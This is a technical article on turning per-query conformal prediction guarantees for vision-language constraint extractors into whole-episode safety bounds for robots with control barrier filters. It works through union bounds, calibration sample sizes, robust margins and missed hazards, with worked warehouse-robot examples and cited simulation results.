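# From per-query conformal coverage to the probability that a robot stays safe for a whole task

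## What is guaranteed per query and what is wanted per task

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses labelled past cases to widen a model's output into a set containing the true answer with a chosen probability, say 99%. Roboticists have begun to apply it to vision-language models (VLMs), AI models that take in images and text and produce text. A VLM can identify hazards that a plain obstacle detector misses, such as a wet floor or the space under a ladder, but it makes mistakes, and nobody can determine how often from the model alone. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to an unmodified VLM that predicts whether driving a car in a certain way is safe, and the resulting guarantee applies to one prediction at a time.

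A robot needs many predictions during a task. The *constraint extractor* is the model that turns camera images into constraints, such as "keep one metre from the forklift". One call to it is a *query*. An *episode* is one complete task, including all its queries and control steps. Conformal prediction can bound the *per-query error rate* α, which is the probability that a single query leaves out a constraint that applies. People near the robot care about the *episode risk* δ, which bounds the probability that anything unsafe happens during the episode.

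Control theorists draw the same distinction between stage-wise chance constraints, which limit the probability of being unsafe at each time step, and joint chance constraints, which limit it over the entire trajectory. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) argue that a guarantee on the trajectory is generally more meaningful for tasks of finite length.

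### From a camera image to a corrected motion

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built the whole pipeline for a robot arm. They take 50 to 200 depth-camera images of a scene, and their software picks out the objects, merges the views into a 3D point cloud for each one and labels it. They then ask a language model, GPT-4o, about each object in turn, for example whether it is unsafe for the arm to hold a cup of water above or around the laptop. They repeat each question and take a majority vote.

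To turn an answer such as "above the laptop is unsafe" into geometry, Brunke and colleagues copy the laptop's points upward until they lie beyond the arm's reach, then fit a smooth closed surface around all the points. They define a function h, called a *control barrier function*, that is negative inside the surface and positive outside it. A *safety filter* runs 45 times a second, replacing the joint velocity commanded by a person or a learned policy with the closest velocity that keeps h from going negative. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a similar process for a robot that drives around, where the constraints come from spoken or written instructions.

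When the arm held a cup of water near a stack of books, it violated some constraint in 70% of time steps without a filter, in 65% with a filter that knew only about collisions, and in none with the full semantic filter. Across 40 trajectories the full filter had no violations. But Brunke and colleagues counted only violations of the constraints that their extractor had produced, so the count could not include a constraint that GPT-4o left out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the filter enforces the constraints it is given, but hardly any evidence that the extractor produces the right ones.

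They tested the extractor on a separate benchmark of just over 50 true constraints. GPT-4o found 99% of them when prompted about one object and one relation at a time, and 78% when a single prompt requested the full list. They also adjusted the prompt until accuracy on their validation data was high enough, so the 99% may overstate the extractor's accuracy on new scenes. Safety depends instead on how often a query is *covered*, meaning that its output contains every constraint that truly applies. Otherwise the query is *uncovered*. If a scene had ten true constraints and the extractor found each one independently with probability 99%, about one query in ten would still be uncovered.

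Nothing in those scenes moved except what the arm carried, so one round of prompts at the start was enough. It is not enough when obstacles move. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Model Already Knows* that VLM pipelines are too slow for the control loop, so designers tend to run them once per episode. To measure in simulation how this affects collisions, they gave one filter the obstacle's true position at the start and never updated it. The arm collided in 4% to 36% of episodes with a stationary obstacle, depending on the tasks, and in 50% to 90% with a moving one. Updating the filter at every step reduced the collision rate with moving obstacles to between 14% and 34%. The updates came from an object tracker and the robot policy's internal attention signals, not from fresh VLM calls, but constraints from a VLM become outdated in the same way. The robot therefore has to query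 repeatedly, and every new query is another chance to miss something.

### What conformal prediction guarantees about one query

Suppose the extractor attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each candidate constraint. *Split* conformal prediction, the simplest version of the method, then goes like this:

1. Collect n calibration cases, meaning images for which people have written down the constraints that truly apply. None of them may have served to train the extractor.
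2. Give each case a *nonconformity score*, a number for how badly the output fits the truth. A natural choice here is 1 minus the lowest confidence that any true constraint received. If the wet floor got 0.9 and the ladder 0.3, the score is 0.7.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q̂.
4. For a new image, output every candidate whose confidence is at least 1 − q̂.

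With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.01, k is 990. If the 990th smallest score is 0.93, the calibrated extractor keeps every constraint whose confidence is at least 0.07.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the resulting set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α. If all orderings of the n old scores and the new case's score are equally likely, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n+1. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k. Ties can only raise this probability. When no scores tie, the probability is exactly k/(n+1), so the error rate in the example with 999 cases is exactly 1% rather than at most 1%, which matters below.

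The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. If a poor extractor gives true constraints low confidence, q̂ rises towards 1 and the output becomes a long list of prohibitions. If true constraints often receive no confidence, the output has to include every possible prohibition, which is valid but useless. The method also needs a minimum amount of data, because k cannot exceed n. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) states this as a condition on (n, α), which requires at least 99 labelled cases when α = 0.01.

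The guarantee has two limits. First, it holds on average over random draws of calibration data and possible test cases, so an extractor can satisfy it while being nearly perfect in bright rooms and poor in dim ones. Second, it requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, though exchangeability is a weaker condition.

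Exchangeability takes some care with robots, because a hundred images from one drive down one aisle are closer to one independent case than to a hundred. It is safer to record many episodes and draw one query at random from each. If a new episode comes from the same mix of buildings and tasks, and the robot behaves as it did during calibration, then a query drawn at random from that episode is exchangeable with the calibration queries. The rate α then holds on average over the positions in an episode, so an episode with T queries contains at most Tα uncovered ones on average.

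### Why the barrier condition keeps the robot safe

On the control side, each constraint becomes a function h of the robot's state x that is nonnegative where the robot is safe. For "keep one metre from the forklift", h can be the distance to the forklift minus one metre. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition for a controller that acts in discrete steps:

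h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η) h(x_t), with 0 < η ≤ 1.

Here x_t is the state at control step t, and η is the share of the remaining margin that the robot may use up in one step. Applying the inequality at each step from the start gives h(x_t) ≥ (1 − η)^t h(x_0). This bound is nonnegative whenever h(x_0) is, so the robot stays safe if it starts in a safe state.

In practice the condition slows the robot as it nears the forklift. A robot driving at 0.25 m/s with ten control steps a second covers 2.5 cm per step. Let η be 0.1. Three metres from the forklift, h is 2 m and the condition allows the robot to lose up to 20 cm of margin in one step, far more than the 2.5 cm it can cover. The condition starts to limit the robot's speed once h falls below 25 cm, which is 1.25 m from the forklift. From there the robot slows down more and more and never crosses the one-metre line.

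At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the robot's intended one among those that satisfy the condition for every constraint. Sometimes no such action exists. Kushwaha and Biron let their filter break the condition at a penalty, record how often this happens, and state explicitly that the relaxed solution no longer certifies anything. Park and colleagues bring the arm to an emergency stop. For a slow robot among stationary hazards, stopping is a solution because h stays constant, and a constant h satisfies the condition whenever it is nonnegative. Stopping is no longer a solution when the hazard is moving towards the robot or when the robot needs room to brake.

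### From covered queries to a safe episode

The two halves now fit together. Suppose every query of the episode is covered, an event called *joint coverage*, and suppose the filter finds a feasible action at every control step. Then every true hazard has its barrier function, every barrier function stays nonnegative, and the robot stays safe. Turned around, an episode can go wrong only if some query was uncovered or the filter at some point had no feasible action. By the *union bound*, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities,

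P(anything unsafe in the episode) ≤ P(some query uncovered) + P(filter has no feasible action at some step).

The inequality holds in one direction only. Many uncovered queries do no harm, either because the robot never enters the area the missing constraint applies to or because the next query detects the hazard in time. It matters a good deal whether harm requires several errors in a row.

The two probabilities on the right also trade off against each other. A larger q̂ makes uncovered queries rarer by adding constraints, but each added constraint removes actions the filter could choose. In the benchmark of Brunke and colleagues, only 60% of the constraints that GPT-4o listed with the better prompts were true, even before any conformal widening. A robot restricted by false constraints may stay safe without finishing its task.

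The derivation also leans on assumptions that neither probability measures:

- The robot moves as commanded. A barrier condition on planned velocities does not protect a robot whose motors or wheels fail to track them.
- Every hazard is in view. Labels describe what people could find in the image, so a query can count as covered while a hazard waits behind a shelf.
- The constraints stay true until the next query arrives, and a new constraint finds the robot still on its safe side.

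Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built a barrier filter for an entire robot arm, including whatever it is holding, and ran it for 1,600 simulated episodes in cluttered scenes. They used the true obstacle labels in place of a VLM's answers, which removes extraction error. Collisions fell from 77% of episodes without the filter to 8.8% with it, so even a perfect extractor did not bring the risk per episode near zero. They attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the sensors never observed, objects slipping in the gripper, and a simulator quirk in which contact with invisible collision shapes upsets velocity tracking. Part of the 8.8% is therefore an artefact, and the benchmark deliberately puts obstacles in the arm's way, so the figure does not carry over to a slow wheeled robot. They also report a limit on obstacle speed for their real arm, because the map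 lags behind a fast obstacle and dodging it can take more joint velocity than the arm has.

### The example robot

As an example, a small delivery robot drives through a warehouse at 0.25 m/s on a ten-minute task. It queries its constraint extractor every 5 seconds, so T = 120. The extractor is conformally calibrated at α = 0.01. The warehouse's operators want δ = 0.05, meaning that at most one task in twenty includes anything unsafe. Hazards become visible from 4 m away. The robot travels 1.25 m between queries and takes 16 seconds to reach a hazard that has just come into view, so it has time for at least three queries on the way.

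Assuming stationary hazards is a real restriction. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 7 m between two queries and could reach the robot from out of sight without appearing in any image, so a faster sensor has to provide protection from moving people. With stationary hazards and a robot that can stop almost immediately, the filter nearly always has a feasible action, and roughly all of the 5% is available for uncovered queries.

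The rate α alone does not determine the probability of at least one uncovered query in an episode of 120. An error rate of 1% means 1.2 uncovered queries per episode on average, but the probability depends on how those queries are distributed across episodes.

| How the uncovered queries fall | Episodes with at least one | Uncovered queries in such an episode |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same episodes | 1% | 120 |
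| Independently of one another | about 70% | 1.7 on average |
| Spread as evenly as possible | 100% | 1 or 2 |

All three rows are compatible with a per-query guarantee that holds exactly as stated. At one extreme, every query in one episode out of a hundred is uncovered, and the other episodes have no errors. At the other extreme, the errors are spread as evenly as possible. With 120 queries per episode and a 1% error rate, episodes average 1.2 errors, so four in five contain one uncovered query, the fifth contains two, and no episode is free of errors. If errors are independent, the probability that an episode contains at least one is 1 − 0.99^120.

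With the same average, the warehouse can keep uncovered queries to 5% of episodes only if they happen to cluster, so that each of those episodes contains 24 on average, or two minutes of wrong output. If the errors are spread over more episodes, α = 0.01 misses the target.

Only the independent case has a clean theorem. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when m new cases are independent draws from the calibration source, the probability that all m are covered is at least (1 − α)^m, and that it approaches this value as the calibration set grows. They conclude that one can hardly do better than the union bound, which divides the allowed error probability among the queries. For the example robot, this means cutting α to about 0.0004.

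Images taken 5 seconds apart in one warehouse are not independent, though. Some evidence on how errors fall when cases share their difficulty comes from text processing. In *PASC*, Kotte (2026) calibrated three models separately to 90% coverage. The models work in sequence on the same sentence: one finds names, one links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and one assigns it a type. Three rates of 90% allow joint coverage anywhere from 70% to 90%, with 72.9% under independence. Kotte measured 86.5% on 500 news sentences. Every failure was in the fifth of the sentences on which the name-finder scored worst, and all three stages were covered in only 30% of those sentences. Glare or an unfamiliar machine could well cause errors to cluster in the same way across a run of camera images. The example robot would then be below 70%, though how far below would have to be measured.

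Kotte also applied the thresholds from news text to Twitter posts and Wikipedia sentences, and joint coverage dropped to 64.8% and 59.0%. Joint coverage can't fall below 70% if each stage keeps its 90% coverage, so at least one stage must have fallen below 90%. This can happen when new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. For a robot moved to a different building, even the range from 1% to 100% could be based on the wrong α.

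Methods for deriving episode risk from the per-query rate differ mainly in how they narrow this range. Some set α so small that the episode risk is tolerable even under the worst arrangement of errors. Others calibrate on entire episodes, so that the data reflect the dependence between queries. Others examine how errors cluster and how many in a row it takes to cause harm. Another option is to count unsafe episodes directly, without using the per-query rate.

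## Making one control step safe despite a perception error

A safety filter checks the barrier condition at the robot's estimated state, which comes from cameras or a laser scanner and is always slightly wrong. If the estimate puts the forklift 20 cm too far away, the filter lets the example robot stop 80 cm from it. The robot then breaks the one-metre rule even though every value of h the filter computed was nonnegative.

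The usual remedy is to require the barrier condition to hold with a margin. Let the *barrier value* B(x, u) be the rate at which h changes when the robot is in state x and takes action u, plus κh(x), where κ is a positive constant. An action satisfies the barrier condition when B(x, u) ≥ 0. This is the continuous-time form of the condition in the previous section. At ten control steps per second, η = 0.1 corresponds to κ = 1 per second.

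### Subtracting the worst case

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, start from a known limit on the error. Suppose the estimate x̂ is never further than e from the true state x, and B changes by at most L per unit of distance between two states. (Such a cap on how fast a function can change is its *Lipschitz constant*.) Then B(x, u) ≥ B(x̂, u) − Le, so a filter that only accepts actions with

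B(x̂, u) ≥ Le

also satisfies the true barrier condition. If such an action exists at every state, h is a *measurement-robust control barrier function*. In general L has a part that grows with the size of the action, so forceful actions need more room than gentle ones.

For the example robot driving straight at the forklift, B is κh minus the speed, and an error of e in the distance changes B by κe. With e = 20 cm, the filter limits the speed to κ times the amount by which the estimated distance exceeds 1.2 m. The robot starts to slow down at an estimated 1.45 m instead of 1.25 m and never gets closer than an estimated 1.2 m, so the true distance is always at least one metre.

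Dean and colleagues tested this on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch within a safe range. When they shifted every pitch reading by 0.2, an ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave the range, while a robust filter designed for an error of 0.2 kept it inside. They then estimated position and pitch from camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled images. Again only the robust filter kept the Segway safe, although the error in that run peaked at 0.201, slightly above the bound the proof relies on. They show only one trajectory per filter in each test, so the tests illustrate the theorem but don't measure a failure rate.

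The error bound e is hard to obtain because it has to hold at every state the robot visits, whereas machine-learning analyses tend to bound the average error, as Dean and colleagues point out. Dean and colleagues also assume that the same state always produces the same measurement, which rules out random sensor noise.

### Getting the error bound from calibration data

*Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (Yang, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) allows random noise and replaces the worst-case error with a conformal quantile. The paper simulates a model car in a hallway. A neural network estimates the car's position and heading from 64 noisy beams of its LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with lasers.

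Calibration takes place at selected states. Yang and colleagues lay a grid over the workspace so that every state is within some distance r of a grid state. At each grid state j they collect many noisy measurements, take the distance between the estimated and the true state as the nonconformity score, and compute the conformal quantile q_j. For any state in the workspace, grid state or not, they then prove that with probability at least 1 − α

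estimation error ≤ max_j q_j + (L_p L_q + 1) r.

The second term covers the gap between a state and its nearest grid state. Moving by r changes the sensor reading by at most L_p r, where L_p is the Lipschitz constant of the sensor. That change in the reading changes the network's estimate by at most L_q L_p r, where L_q is the network's Lipschitz constant. The last r is the distance between the two true states.

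This extension is the weaker part of the argument in practice. Yang and colleagues estimated the constants by sampling, which can underestimate them. Around corners, a finite L_p may not exist, because the distance measured by a laser beam jumps to a much larger value when the beam moves just past an edge.

The car also moves between measurements, so Yang and colleagues choose a total allowance Δ larger than the error bound and design the robust filter for an error of Δ. The filter computes an action and holds it until the car, at its highest possible speed, could have moved by the difference between Δ and the error bound. At that moment, called a trigger time, the car takes a new measurement and the filter computes a new action.

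The main theorem shows that if the car is safe at one trigger, it stays safe until the next with probability at least 1 − α. For m intervals, the paper proves that the probability of staying safe is at least (1 − α)^m. The proof multiplies the probabilities, which requires the perception error bound to hold with probability 1 − α at each trigger regardless of what happened before. That is plausible for noise drawn afresh for every scan, but much less plausible for a VLM that overlooks a glass door, because it will probably overlook the door in the next image too.

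In the simulation, setting α = 0.25 gave an error bound of 0.34, in a hallway 1.5 wide in the same units. With Δ = 0.35 the car stayed safe in 93 of 100 runs of 30 seconds, compared with 16 of 100 for an ordinary barrier filter.

The theorem accounts for very little of the 93%. The slack between 0.34 and 0.35 is so small that the filter has to recompute its action about every 7 milliseconds at the top speed the control limits allow. A run then has more than 4,000 intervals, and 0.75 to the power of 4,000 is practically zero. The car probably did much better because it can move only about 0.01 units in one interval, so a single bad estimate hardly matters if the next one is good.

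### Calibrating the barrier value itself

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that doesn't know what a nearby pedestrian will do next. A model predicts the pedestrian's motion, and the filter uses that prediction to compute a predicted barrier value B̂. The true value B is known only afterwards. Gonzales and colleagues calibrate the gap |B − B̂| directly, so they don't need a Lipschitz constant to convert errors in the predicted motion into errors in the barrier value. A prediction error that doesn't affect safety therefore adds nothing to the margin.

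They use *conformal risk control*, a relative of conformal prediction that bounds the average of a loss instead of the probability of a miss. For a safety margin λ, the loss is the part of the error that the margin fails to absorb:

loss(λ) = max(0, |B − B̂| − λ).

The calibrated margin λ̂ is the smallest λ for which the average loss on the calibration data, plus a correction for the finite amount of data, is at most α. Here α limits the average loss and has the units of the barrier value, so it is not a probability, unlike the per-query error rate also written α.

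Successive moments of an encounter are not exchangeable, so Gonzales and colleagues use a version that gives more weight to recent data. It keeps the expected loss to at most α + β, where β is a penalty for the remaining departure from exchangeability. They acknowledge that β is difficult to compute and expect it to be small when conditions change gradually. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) write more bluntly about the same technique in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, saying that the weights are heuristics because the penalty is unknown in practice.

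The step from an average to a probability uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity with a small average can be large. For any ε > 0,

P(loss > ε) ≤ (expected loss)/ε ≤ (α + β)/ε.

Choosing ε = (α + β)/γ makes the right-hand side equal to γ. So with probability at least 1 − γ, the loss is at most ε, which means that |B − B̂| ≤ λ̂ + ε. If the filter accepts only actions with B̂ ≥ λ̂ + ε, then B ≥ 0 with at least that probability. The true barrier condition then holds, and a robot that is safe at step k satisfies

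P(h(x_{k+1}) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − γ.

The extra margin can be large. In the experiments, h is the squared distance to the pedestrian in metres, minus 1, and κ is 1. Suppose calibration gives λ̂ = 0.25, with α = 0.01, β = 0 and γ = 0.01. Then ε = 1, and B̂ must be at least 1.25. If the robot and the pedestrian both stand still, B̂ equals h, leaving out a small allowance for the time between control updates. Their squared distance must then be at least 2.25, which means staying 1.5 m apart instead of 1 m. With λ̂ alone the distance would be 1.12 m, so most of the extra space comes from Markov's inequality. If β were 0.01, the distance would grow to 1.8 m.

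Markov's inequality is this conservative because it has to hold even for the worst distribution with a given average. An ordinary conformal quantile of |B − B̂| would give a margin that holds with probability 1 − γ without using Markov's inequality, at least for exchangeable data.

### What happened in the simulated encounters

The filter that Gonzales and colleagues tested differs from the one in the theorem. At each step, a small neural network trained on calibrated margins predicts a new λ̂ from the positions of the robot and the pedestrian and a few other features. They use this prediction online and do not mention adding ε. They set α = 0.01 and say that this should roughly correspond to 99% safety, but in the theorem α doesn't determine the probability, because any γ can be chosen for the same α, and ε changes with it.

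In the first scenario, a robot and a pedestrian meet head-on, and the pedestrian randomly passes on the left or right. Each method had 100 runs of 8 seconds, or 80 control steps. In the second scenario, the robot moves through a crowd simulated by a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians, with 100 runs for each of five start-goal pairs.

| Scenario and method | Collisions | Safety violations | Reached the goal |
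|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, ordinary barrier filter | 16% | 57% | 100% |
| Head-on, fixed margin | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| Head-on, adaptive margin | 2% | 15% | 78% |
| Crowd, ordinary barrier filter | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Crowd, fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Crowd, adaptive margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |
| Crowd, sampling-based planner | 34.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% |

A violation here means breaking the safety constraint, which can happen without a collision. The adaptive margin reduces collisions in the crowd from 38.8% to 3.0%, and the robot still usually reaches its goal. A fixed margin for the whole encounter makes the robot so cautious in the head-on test that it reaches its goal in only 14 of 100 runs.

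Gonzales and colleagues admit that the robot falls slightly short of the 99% target, and attribute this to the imperfect network. They also warn that both versions will perform worse if people behave differently from those in the offline data.

### From one step to many

If the violation rate counts runs, as the collision rate does, then the 15% in the head-on test neither confirms nor refutes a limit of 1% per step. That limit allows about 80 violating steps among the 8,000 steps of the 100 runs, and these could all fall in one run or be spread over 80 runs.

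As with queries, we can conclude very little about K steps from a guarantee for one step without a further assumption about how failures cluster. The example robot takes 6,000 control steps in ten minutes, so a guarantee that allows a 1% chance of failure at each step would allow an average of 60 unsafe steps per task.

Chaining the steps is also a problem, because the theorem applies only to a robot that is safe at step k. After a violation, it gives no guarantee for step k + 1. In the crowd, the robot with the adaptive margin sometimes came too close to someone and then recovered without a collision. Gonzales and colleagues leave stronger guarantees for such moments to future work.

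Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) cover more than one step in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*. They record complete runs and score each one by its largest estimation error at any sampling time. With probability 1 − α, the conformal quantile of these scores bounds the error at all sampling times of a new run simultaneously. Errors within a run may depend on one another in any way, because each run counts as one case.

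In a simulation, a vehicle that sees only noisy positions has to pass between round obstacles. Calibration on 500 runs with α = 0.05 gave an error radius of 0.0742. The vehicle is therefore guaranteed to avoid the obstacles for the full 5 seconds (250 sampling intervals) with probability at least 95%.

This requires more than the one-step result does. The true state must be available during calibration, and the calibration runs, including the controller's behaviour, must be exchangeable with the new run. Jahanshahi and Chen's method also requires a valid limit on how fast the error can grow between samples, and its filter must find an acceptable action throughout.

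### A hazard without a barrier function

In all of these papers, the filter is given the set of hazards in advance. The error is in a quantity such as a distance, a heading or a pedestrian's next move, and a larger margin can absorb it. A robot that gets its constraints from a VLM can also fail because the VLM omits a hazard.

*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a VLM names pairs of objects that are dangerous together and the spatial relations to avoid. The system then locates the objects using image segmentation and depth data, and builds a 3D risk field around each hazardous region to steer the robot's motion. If the VLM doesn't name a pair, the system builds no risk field for it, so there is no field to enlarge.

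The same goes for barrier functions. Suppose the warehouse has a forklift and a wet floor, and the extractor lists only the forklift. Raising the margin from 20 cm to 2 m keeps the robot further from the forklift, but it doesn't keep the robot off the wet floor unless the wet area happens to lie within the enlarged zone.

One could put both kinds of error on the same scale by scoring each calibration image by its largest distance error, or as infinite if a hazard is missing. Suppose α is 0.01. If the extractor misses a hazard in 2% of the images, the conformal quantile is infinite, so no finite margin is enough. If it misses one in 0.5% of the images, the quantile can be finite, but the omissions, which the margin does not prevent, use up half of the permitted failures.

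The same distinction arises in object detection. Taylor and colleagues point out that methods that calibrate margins only around detected objects ignore missed objects. In one study of railway signals, researchers enlarged the detected boxes until they also covered missed signals. This cannot work on an image with no detections, and two of the three detectors tested could not reach the target error rate at any margin.

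Making the detector report more objects does work. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) first calibrates the confidence a detection needs to count, then the margins around the boxes, so that the guarantee accounts for undetected objects. False detections do not violate the guarantee, which still holds in an example where the detector mistakes the moon for a kite.

Each false detection can become a constraint on the robot's actions. Taylor and colleagues calibrated the confidence threshold of a standard detector so that it would miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. This produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image in photographs of fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, and between 43 and 117 in night-time driving images. A filter that put a barrier around every false alarm in a night-time image would often have no action left to choose, and the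 detector would still miss up to a fifth of the real objects on average.

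## Dividing the risk among a thousand control steps

If each of T steps fails with probability at most α′, the union bound limits the probability of any failure in an episode to Tα′. A designer who wants an episode risk of at most δ can therefore set α′ = δ/T. The bound holds even if the failures are dependent. Kushwaha and Biron derived such a bound for their barrier filter, but explained why they couldn't use it in their own experiments.

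### A margin for prediction error

Their filter has to predict where an action will take the robot without knowing the robot's equations of motion. They record 10,000 transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. They expand every state into a longer list of numbers z, which contains the original coordinates and 32 nonlinear features. Then they fit two matrices A and B so that

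z_{t+1} ≈ A z_t + B u_t,

where u_t is the action. Describing nonlinear motion as linear motion in a larger space of features is the idea behind *Koopman* methods. The barrier function is h(z) = c·z + d, with c a fixed list of weights and d a constant. The barrier condition is then linear in the action, which makes the filter's optimisation problem easy to solve.

The prediction is never exact. Let r_t be the difference between the true z_{t+1} and the predicted one. Only c·r_t, the resulting error in h, matters for safety. Kushwaha and Biron compute |c·r| on 2,000 further transitions and take a high quantile of these values as their margin ρ. The filter accepts an action only if

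h(A z_t + B u_t) ≥ (1 − η) h(z_t) + ρ.

Whenever |c·r_t| ≤ ρ, the true next value of h is at least (1 − η) h(z_t), which is the ordinary barrier condition. If ρ is a conformal quantile, the bound on |c·r_t| holds with probability at least 1 − α for one constraint at one step.

With J constraints and T steps, there are TJ occasions on which an error could exceed its margin. The union bound gives

P(every error stays within its margin) ≥ 1 − TJα′,

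so α′ = δ/(TJ) is enough for an episode risk of δ, provided that the filter always finds an acceptable action.

### What 2,000 calibration cases can resolve

Kushwaha and Biron work this out for T = 1,000 steps, J = 2 constraints and δ = 0.02, so each step needs α′ = 10⁻⁵. The conformal quantile would be the 2,001st smallest of 2,000 scores, so ρ has to be infinite. No action then satisfies the constraint, because ρ is on the side of the inequality that the action has to exceed, although Kushwaha and Biron describe the constraint as trivially satisfied.

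A set of n calibration cases cannot resolve an error rate below 1/(n+1), which is why α = 0.01 required 99 cases. With 2,000 cases the limit is about 5×10⁻⁴, and a rate of 10⁻⁵ requires 99,999. If δ = 0.02 is divided equally across two constraints at every step, 2,000 cases could support a guarantee for at most 20 steps.

The experiments use less strict margins, set at the 95th percentile (α = 0.05). At that level, the union bound reaches 100% after ten steps.

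More data alone would not be enough, because the calibration transitions come from random actions, while the deployed robot follows a learned policy that changes during training and takes the robot to different states. Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that this mismatch generally violates exchangeability, and recommend checking during training whether the actual errors stay below ρ. They ask readers to treat the measured errors as "a marginal calibration diagnostic", not as certified coverage over an episode.

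### What a wide margin does to the filter

With a margin ρ, even a slow robot among stationary hazards can no longer rely on stopping. Stopping keeps h constant, so it is acceptable only if h ≥ (1 − η)h + ρ, which means h ≥ ρ/η. For the example robot η is 0.1, so with a prediction error of 2 cm per step it must stay 20 cm further from the forklift. If it gets closer than that, it has to back away, and it may not have room.

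Kushwaha and Biron tested their filter on simulated robots whose margins differ by a factor of about 2,000. The table compares the same learning algorithm with and without the filter.

| Task | Limit on | ρ | Unsafe steps without filter | Unsafe steps with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | cart position | 0.0009 | 23% | 0% |
| CartPole, tracking | cart position | 0.0009 | 35% | 0% |
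| Quadrotor, tracking | altitude | 0.0013 | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| Walker | speed | 0.698 | 77.8% | 37.0% |
| HalfCheetah | speed | 1.782 | 97.9% | 82.8% |

CartPole is a cart that balances a pole, while Walker and HalfCheetah are running robots. The runners' speed changes abruptly whenever a foot hits the ground, which the linear model predicts badly. Adding more features did not help much. The filter then requires the predicted speed after the next step to be at least ρ below the limit, which the motors often cannot achieve. When they cannot, the filter has to relax this condition and loses its guarantee. This happened often on the two runners but almost never on CartPole and the quadrotor.

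Kushwaha and Biron's second explanation is less convincing. They argue that once a runner is far above the speed limit, the right-hand side of the condition becomes negative and any action satisfies it. But with η = 0.9, as in these experiments, the right-hand side for a Walker with h = −8 is 0.1 × (−8) + 0.698, or about −0.1. To satisfy the condition, the Walker would have to undo nearly all of its excess speed in a single step. More likely, the condition was impossible to satisfy in this case too.

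The tasks differ in more than their margins, so the table doesn't prove that ρ alone determines whether the filter works. But Walker's speed limit was achievable, since a method that only penalises the average amount of violation brought unsafe steps down to 3.3%, with a slightly higher reward than the filtered robot.

Making the barrier condition stricter on Walker made the results worse. With η = 0.7, the filter overrode the policy at 85% of steps and the robot hardly learned to walk. With η = 0.5, the condition was impossible to satisfy at most steps, the filter kept relaxing it, and 84.5% of steps were unsafe. Each setting had only one training run. These runs used margins designed for a 5% error rate per step, and a rate of 10⁻⁵ would require a wider margin.

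*Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) reports a milder case, in which a simulated robot balances on a ball and must avoid moving obstacles. Ten times a second, the robot predicts each obstacle's position at 25 steps over the next 2.5 seconds, and enlarges the obstacle at each step by a conformal radius with α = 0.1. The radius grows from 1.7 cm at the first step to 61 cm at the last.

In 30 random scenes, enlarging the radii reduced the number of runs with a collision from seven to zero. It also made the robot take a longer detour, with a typical smallest clearance of 28 cm, compared with 13 cm for a planner given the obstacles' future motion. At about 5% of planning moments, the planner could not satisfy every barrier condition and relaxed some. The wider radii can't be the only reason, because the planner without them relaxed the conditions slightly more often. Predictions that keep changing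 also make the conditions impossible to satisfy at times.

In a 90-second run among three obstacles, the robot that planned around enlarged obstacles still had one collision. Vu and Nguyen explain that their guarantee covers one prediction step and one obstacle, not a whole run. They note that the union bound would require larger radii, which they did not test. The run has 900 planning steps, so even if only the nearest prediction for each of the three obstacles matters at each step, there are 2,700 chances for an error. Dividing a 10% risk for the whole run evenly among them would require 26,999 calibration cases. They had 4,000, taken from 200 recorded trajectories.

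### The example robot's share per query

The numbers are smaller for the example robot because it has to divide the risk among queries, not control steps. A single score takes care of all the constraints in an image, so J is 1. With 120 queries and δ = 0.05,

α′ = 0.05/120 ≈ 4.17×10⁻⁴,

which requires at least 2,399 calibration queries. If each one comes from a separate ten-minute episode, to keep the cases independent, the warehouse has to record 400 hours of driving. A method that scores whole episodes would make better use of these recordings.

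With exactly 2,399 cases, the threshold q̂ is the highest score among them, so a single mislabelled image can determine how the robot behaves in every future task. With ten times as many cases, q̂ would be about the tenth-highest score, and one bad label would have much less effect on it.

Calibrating on queries drawn from random points of an episode limits only the average error rate, but this is enough because the probability of at least one uncovered query cannot exceed the expected number of uncovered queries.

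Assuming independent errors would reduce the number of calibration queries only from 2,399 to 2,339, since the requirement (1 − α′)^120 ≥ 0.95 gives α′ ≈ 4.27×10⁻⁴. The union bound overestimates the risk only because it counts an episode once for each uncovered query, and few episodes have more than one when errors are rare and independent.

Clustering makes a much bigger difference. If an affected episode contains m uncovered queries on average, then

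P(at least one uncovered query) = Tα/m.

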